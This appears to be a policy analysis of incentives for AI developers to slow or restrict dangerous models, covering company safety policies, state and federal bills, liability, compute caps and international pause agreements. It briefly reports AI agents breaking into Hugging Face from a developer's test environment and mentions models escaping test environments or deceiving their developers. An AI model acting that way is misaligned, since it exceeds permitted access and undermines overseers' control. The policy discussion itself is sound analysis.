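In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure systems in August, computing time for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, and a 17.2 per cent rise for other models made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. From these three numbers we can work out how much of the total each group had. For a 17.2 per cent rise to replace 85 per cent of a 59.2 per cent fall, the other models must have started with about 0.85 × 59.2/17.2 = 2.9 times as much computing as Astra. Out of every 100 units, the change was therefore roughly this:

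| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

A restriction that cut work on Astra by more than half reduced the total by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI thinks researchers found other uses for the freed chips. That makes sense for any company with large fixed computing bills, because an idle chip costs almost as much as a busy one. The data cover only reinforcement learning and a single week, and some of the rise in other work may have come from projects that were restarting anyway after the July shutdown.

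The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the figures as a measure of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. This is a little unfair, since OpenAI meant the restriction to contain one dangerous model, not to slow its research overall. Moving chips from Astra to weaker models probably reduced the immediate danger, but the researchers could use the time to improve those models or test ideas for Astra's successors.

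Pausing one model is therefore a poor way to slow a developer down. To slow down, a company would have to limit its total computing or reserve the chips freed by the pause for safety work. OpenAI similarly says that debates about the pace of AI should consider how best to use computing affected by new controls.

Employees can also press a company to slow down, but they depend on it for their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported. The three dispute this account, accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, and fear that the way it communicated the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement.

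### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous ability and the protections each level required. The company committed to pause development and release if it could not put a level's protections in place before a model reached that level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic removed that commitment in the version of February 24, 2026.

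In the new policy, Anthropic repeated its argument that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who defended the more flexible policy as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

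Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the fixed trigger with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review. These could give the public more information than the old policy did, but they do not oblige the company to stop. That is the main complaint of critics such as the Center for AI Safety and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute.

The mast metaphor supports the critics' argument. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows that he will want to steer towards the Sirens once he hears them. A promise to pause similarly takes the decision away from a company's managers when rivals and investors press them hardest. If the company can drop the promise because a rival is moving fast, the promise gives no protection in a race, where it matters most.

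Anthropic's best defence is that an unkept promise is worse than none, because outsiders would rely on it. The company may also be right that pausing alone for a long time would let a competitor take the lead. But this argument is weaker for short pauses. Five months later, OpenAI stopped important training for two weeks without any agreement from its rivals and still had a very successful launch.

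Customers do not seem to have minded the change. Axios cites data from the company Ramp showing that in April, two months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time. Its run rate also grew more than fivefold between February and the end of October. Better coding agents probably explain most of that growth, and any customers who left over the broken promise were too few to show in the figures.

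## How law and agreements could change the incentives

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because its rivals had not made the same promise. A law could solve that problem by binding Anthropic and its rivals alike. It also matters whether a rule covers models that developers use only internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own test environment, so a rule that applied only to products would not have covered them.

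The main measures stood like this on December 9, 2026:

| Measure | Status | Does it reach internal research? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Partly, through reports on risks |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Partly, through reports on risks |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Partly, through audits of the developer |
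| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced in July 2026, since revised | Yes in the July version, which let the government suspend development |
| MONITOR Act (federal) | Introduced on December 3, 2026 | Approval applies to releases |
| SAFE AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft | Yes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (federal) | Introduced in September 2026 | Yes |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (California) | Introduced on December 7, 2026 | Yes |

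The next Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Any federal bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Disclosure and audits

Existing state laws mostly discourage developers from hiding information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

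California's SB 53 applies to some internal research. Large developers' frameworks must cover catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and the developers must regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of those risks. But the law does not require a developer to stop using a model that it has assessed as dangerous.

The fines are small relative to developers' revenue. RAISE caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is six and a half minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its October run rate of $81 billion a year, and about 17 hours of revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

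A fine deters a company from hiding an incident only if

fine × chance of being caught > gain from hiding it

If reporting an incident would delay a new model by a week, and the model would raise Anthropic's revenue by a tenth, hiding the incident would be worth about $156 million. Even if the state were certain to find out, a $1 million fine would cancel less than 1 per cent of that gain. With an even chance of being caught, the fine would have to be more than $312 million to make hiding the incident unprofitable on average.

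Developers have other reasons to comply, since a company caught lying to a regulator may lose customers and face lawsuits from shareholders. These laws therefore depend mainly on reputation, and they work only if companies report the incidents that matter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state definitions of a critical safety incident cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Otherwise they generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, so a break-in that exposes data but injures nobody may not count.

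The European Union has a similar problem. Its AI Act requires providers of frontier models to report serious incidents. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software libraries. The company also has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The article suggests that uncertainty about what the law covers may be part of the reason.

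Outside auditors could find what a company leaves out. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's task force on advanced AI has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. California lawmakers want to go further and place independent auditors inside the companies, according to *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026). But a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, as sellers did under the Common Criteria. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the auditors and collecting the fees itself.

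Disclosure became the main legal approach after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that included liability, in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) found that several later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability. A coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports told Senate leaders in September that disclosure is not enough. It wants the government to set binding standards, and independent evaluators to examine models before developers deploy them, "both internally and externally".

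Congress could also override the state laws. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, would block state and local laws on AI model development for three years (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that it could displace the state laws on frontier developers. In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would have done something similar and given AI companies a legal duty of care (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A single federal rule is easier to follow than fifty state rules, but the public loses protection if the federal rule is weaker. None of the three main federal proposals from December would override stronger state laws.

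### Approval before release

Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need a licence to release an advanced model. Its revenue would then depend on safety, which is a much stronger incentive than a fine. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by a fifth, each month without approval would cost the company about $1.35 billion, or 1,350 times New York's maximum fine for a first violation.

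The US government already does something like this case by case. In June 2026, it restricted the release of GPT-5.6 Sol and made Anthropic take two models offline. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. A law could also set known criteria and deadlines, which would give developers less reason to suspect officials of rewarding friends or punishing critics.

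The FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and MONITOR would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. FRONTIER and MONITOR would leave testing to independent organisations, whereas SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

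A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which has not become law, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A shutdown order can stop a model on the developer's computers, but not copies that other people have downloaded.

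A regulator needs enough skilled staff to test every new model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, under which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to keep pace with every frontier release. If CAISI fell behind, it would have to delay safe models or approve some without testing them properly. The institute adds that, with only about five frontier laboratories, the government might be able to do the testing itself, faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

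A more serious problem is that requiring approval before release can make internal use more attractive. A developer's most dangerous models may then be the ones outsiders know least about. SAFE would address this by also requiring tests before internal deployment. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July version of FRONTIER would have let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment.

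#### How dangerous is dangerous enough?

A power to block models is limited by the conditions for using it. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

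SB 53 uses similar numbers to define a catastrophic risk, but only to decide what developers must assess and report. If these numbers become the test for blocking a release, the government may have to show that a disaster is likely before it can act. A model that could help thieves rob hundreds of small clinics might not meet that test, because proving a billion dollars of damage in advance would be hard.

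Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the bill. This supports the critics, because Anthropic had said it wanted binding rules and then wrote rules that its allies in the safety movement considered too weak.

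### Making developers pay for harm

Liability gives a developer a reason to add any safeguard that costs less than the damages victims could otherwise collect, and it doesn't require a regulator to decide in advance which safeguards the developer needs. An article in Lawfare argues that the threat of court judgments and expensive settlements can lead AI companies to adopt better safety practices.

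The hypothetical developer in the previous section bore 10 per cent of the harm from attacks that used its model. If courts made it pay for a fifth of the rest, its share would rise to 28 per cent. That is above the threshold of about 23 per cent at which account checks were worth their cost if customers stayed, but below the threshold of about 47 per cent that applied if customers and attackers could move to a rival without such checks. Liability therefore works better when it applies to every developer.

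The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would include actions during internal research, such as the Hugging Face break-in. But it seems to exclude cases where a thief uses Claude to steal a hospital's records, because the thief intended the theft.

#### Proof and the attacker in between

A hospital suing a developer would have to show which model the thief used and that the attack would have failed without it. The hospital doesn't have the developer's records of what the model did, and if the thief ran an open-weight model at home, there may be no records at all. Even Anthropic, which can see what attackers do with Claude, can only estimate how much additional harm Claude helped them do.

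The Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model bill for states that would make this easier. It imposes strict liability for catastrophic harm, so a developer must pay even if it was careful. Victims would still have to show that the AI model caused the harm, but not that there was negligence or a defect.

When a criminal misuses a model, the victim may also struggle to hold the developer liable, because courts are often reluctant to make one party pay for another's crime. The victim's case is stronger if the developer could have foreseen the misuse and cheaply prevented it. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute treats the developer as the manufacturer of a product. Courts could hold developers, distributors and companies that deploy the model jointly liable, and set each one's share by how much it contributed to the harm.

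From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* argues that makers of general-purpose tools should not be liable for everything people do with them. If makers of electric motors were liable for every guided bomb, it says, they would stop making motors strong enough for blenders and dialysis machines. It proposes that lawmakers regulate particular uses instead. The comparison is fair for a model that someone has downloaded and altered, but weaker for a model on the developer's own computers, because the developer can monitor it and switch it off when someone misuses it, which a motor maker cannot do. The comparison also fails when an agent attacks a company by itself, since there is no user to regulate.

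#### Damage that no company could pay for

Liability is a weaker incentive when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, and its developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer's expected payment is only $50 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $100 million a year would save society a net $400 million a year, but adding it would leave the developer $50 million a year worse off.

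Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance for damages they couldn't pay themselves, but insurers might not have enough money for a catastrophe either. Liability therefore works better against thefts and ransom attacks, whose damages a large developer could pay, than against the disasters described in its own safety framework. Those disasters need rules that apply before the harm happens.

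#### Open-weight models

Under the Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill, a developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model or any altered version of it. This would give developers a reason to remove attack material from training, as Moonshot did, or to test what a little extra training could restore.

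Liability would also give developers of open-weight models a reason not to publish them at all. Volunteers who maintain open-source software might then lose a cheap tool, and users might turn to models from countries where American victims would struggle to collect damages, such as China, where Moonshot and Z.ai are based. Liability could therefore affect careful domestic developers more than foreign ones.

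*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes two alternatives to ordinary lawsuits. Developers could get immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure, or a fund could compensate victims regardless of who was at fault. Immunity encourages audits but removes the threat of being sued, which makes a developer go beyond what the auditor checks. A fund would help a robbed hospital quickly, but it would make developers more careful only if riskier ones had to pay more into it.

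### Limits on automated research

The mildest measure aimed at research automation would require developers to report it. OpenAI says that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

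Such reports would need common definitions, because Anthropic and OpenAI now measure different things. Epoch AI's list of research tasks could give companies a shared basis.

Public tracking could also make the race more dangerous, since teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model are safest when nobody knows how skilled anyone is. Developers could limit this risk by reporting the details to a regulator in confidence and publishing only general results.

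California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would require developers to publish independently verified monthly figures on how they divide their computing between reducing risk, research and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill would also cap the computing used to build more capable systems. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the wider package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

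A cap on all such work avoids the problem that OpenAI found in August, when researchers who could no longer use some of their computing for Astra moved most of it to other models. But capping the share of computing works poorly when the total is growing. Under a 25 per cent cap, a developer with a million chips could use 250,000 of them to build stronger models. If it tripled its chips in a year, the same cap would allow 750,000. To hold the number at 250,000, the state would have to lower the cap to about 8 per cent by the end of the year, which may be why the bill provides for quarterly changes.

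Officials would also have to decide what counts as research. When a researcher uses a coding agent to write training code, the agent runs on the same kind of chip that serves customers, and a developer might record that use as either research or serving customers. So the independent verifiers would need access to the work itself as well as the electricity bill.

SAFE would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow or how much a developer puts into building them, and require set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. This would be more flexible than a ban written into law, because CAISI could change its requirements as it learned more.

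Most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow about fourteenfold in that time. Congress can write bills faster than it used to. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that FRONTIER went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks. But FRONTIER had not passed by December, and Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, had not formally joined the revised version.

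#### Bans

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI far beyond human ability and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would reach models people already use.

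In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Its effect would depend on whether it covered only research done without human involvement or any use of AI to build better AI. SAFE's required levels of human oversight fall between these two options, but they would work only if an inspector could tell whether a person was really supervising the agent or just approving everything it suggested.

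### Would the rules hand the lead to China?

The most common objection to all these measures is that they slow only the developers who obey them. A limit on some laboratories could help the others catch up, and an American limit could help China. If a less careful developer took the lead, the world would face the same danger with fewer safeguards, and the United States would also have lost an economic and military advantage.

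The gap between American and Chinese developers is small enough that a cap on American research could close much of it. The AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, are 4 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber ability. Suppose the American lead is five months and a cap slows American research by a quarter. Over a year, American developers would make nine months of progress instead of twelve, and the lead would shrink to two months if Chinese developers kept their speed.

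But some of these measures put much more of the lead at risk than others. Publishing a safety framework or letting in an auditor takes almost no computing power away from research. Waiting two months for approval to sell a model costs revenue, but the developer can keep working on the next one unless the rule also covers internal use. Only limits on research, or long delays to internal deployment, directly slow frontier development. The argument from China is therefore a poor reason to oppose SB 53, a moderate reason to oppose MONITOR, and a strong reason to be careful with compute caps.

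How quickly the followers advance also depends partly on the leader. In June, Meserole warned Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) about adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs without permission. The copy gains some of the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards. If Chinese developers rely on distillation, slower American progress would leave them less to copy, and they could copy almost nothing from an unreleased model. Meserole's testimony does not estimate how much of China's progress comes from distillation. He also directs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members lose business to such copies.

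Security rules can even protect the lead, because the theft of a model would quickly erase it. Chip export controls are also meant to protect the lead, but some chips get past them. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed.

None of this shows that the United States could stop frontier research for years without losing its lead. It could do that only if China stopped too. China has some reason to consider stopping, since anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can use it against a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one.

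### Agreements to stop together

Anthropic sets demanding conditions for a joint pause. Several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to settle in advance what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Such an agreement would be designed to cover internal research, because a pause on releases alone would let the laboratories keep racing in private.

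The hardest part of an agreement is checking that each side complies. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors could count missiles and watch the other side destroy them. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and it uses the same chips as ordinary commercial work. Anthropic also points out that the reward for cheating is enormous.

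A developer with a million chips could promise to use them only for customers, then secretly train a model on 100,000 of them. An inspector who measured the data centre's electricity use would see nothing unusual, because customer demand can vary by more than 10% between day and night. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, those chips could do as much after a year as 300,000 could at the start. Inspectors would therefore have to examine what the chips were doing, which could expose trade secrets and customer data that the developer would want to protect.

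Inspectors could still limit the scale of cheating even if they could not prevent it, because a run on half a million chips is harder to hide than one on a few thousand. The monthly reports in California's bill would give states practice in verifying how developers use their computing power. Anthropic says its research institute will work with others on verification systems, but warns that the systems for past arms treaties took decades to build and that AI developers do not have that long.

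Waiting for perfect verification lets every developer carry on in the meantime. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, and wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. OpenAI's two-week pause suggests that at least short slowdowns are possible without a treaty.

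The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) already have a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in advanced models. If one company finds that its agents can escape a common type of test environment, it can warn the others before they make the same mistake. Sharing this information makes safety easier for all of them, and the agreement can cover internal research as well as products.

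The arrangement does not require anyone to slow down, and it leaves out Chinese developers and SpaceX. Companies may also withhold information for legal reasons. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what they may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain information they give to the government voluntarily. The antitrust question would matter even more for a joint pause, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. American developers would probably need explicit government permission before they could safely agree to pause.
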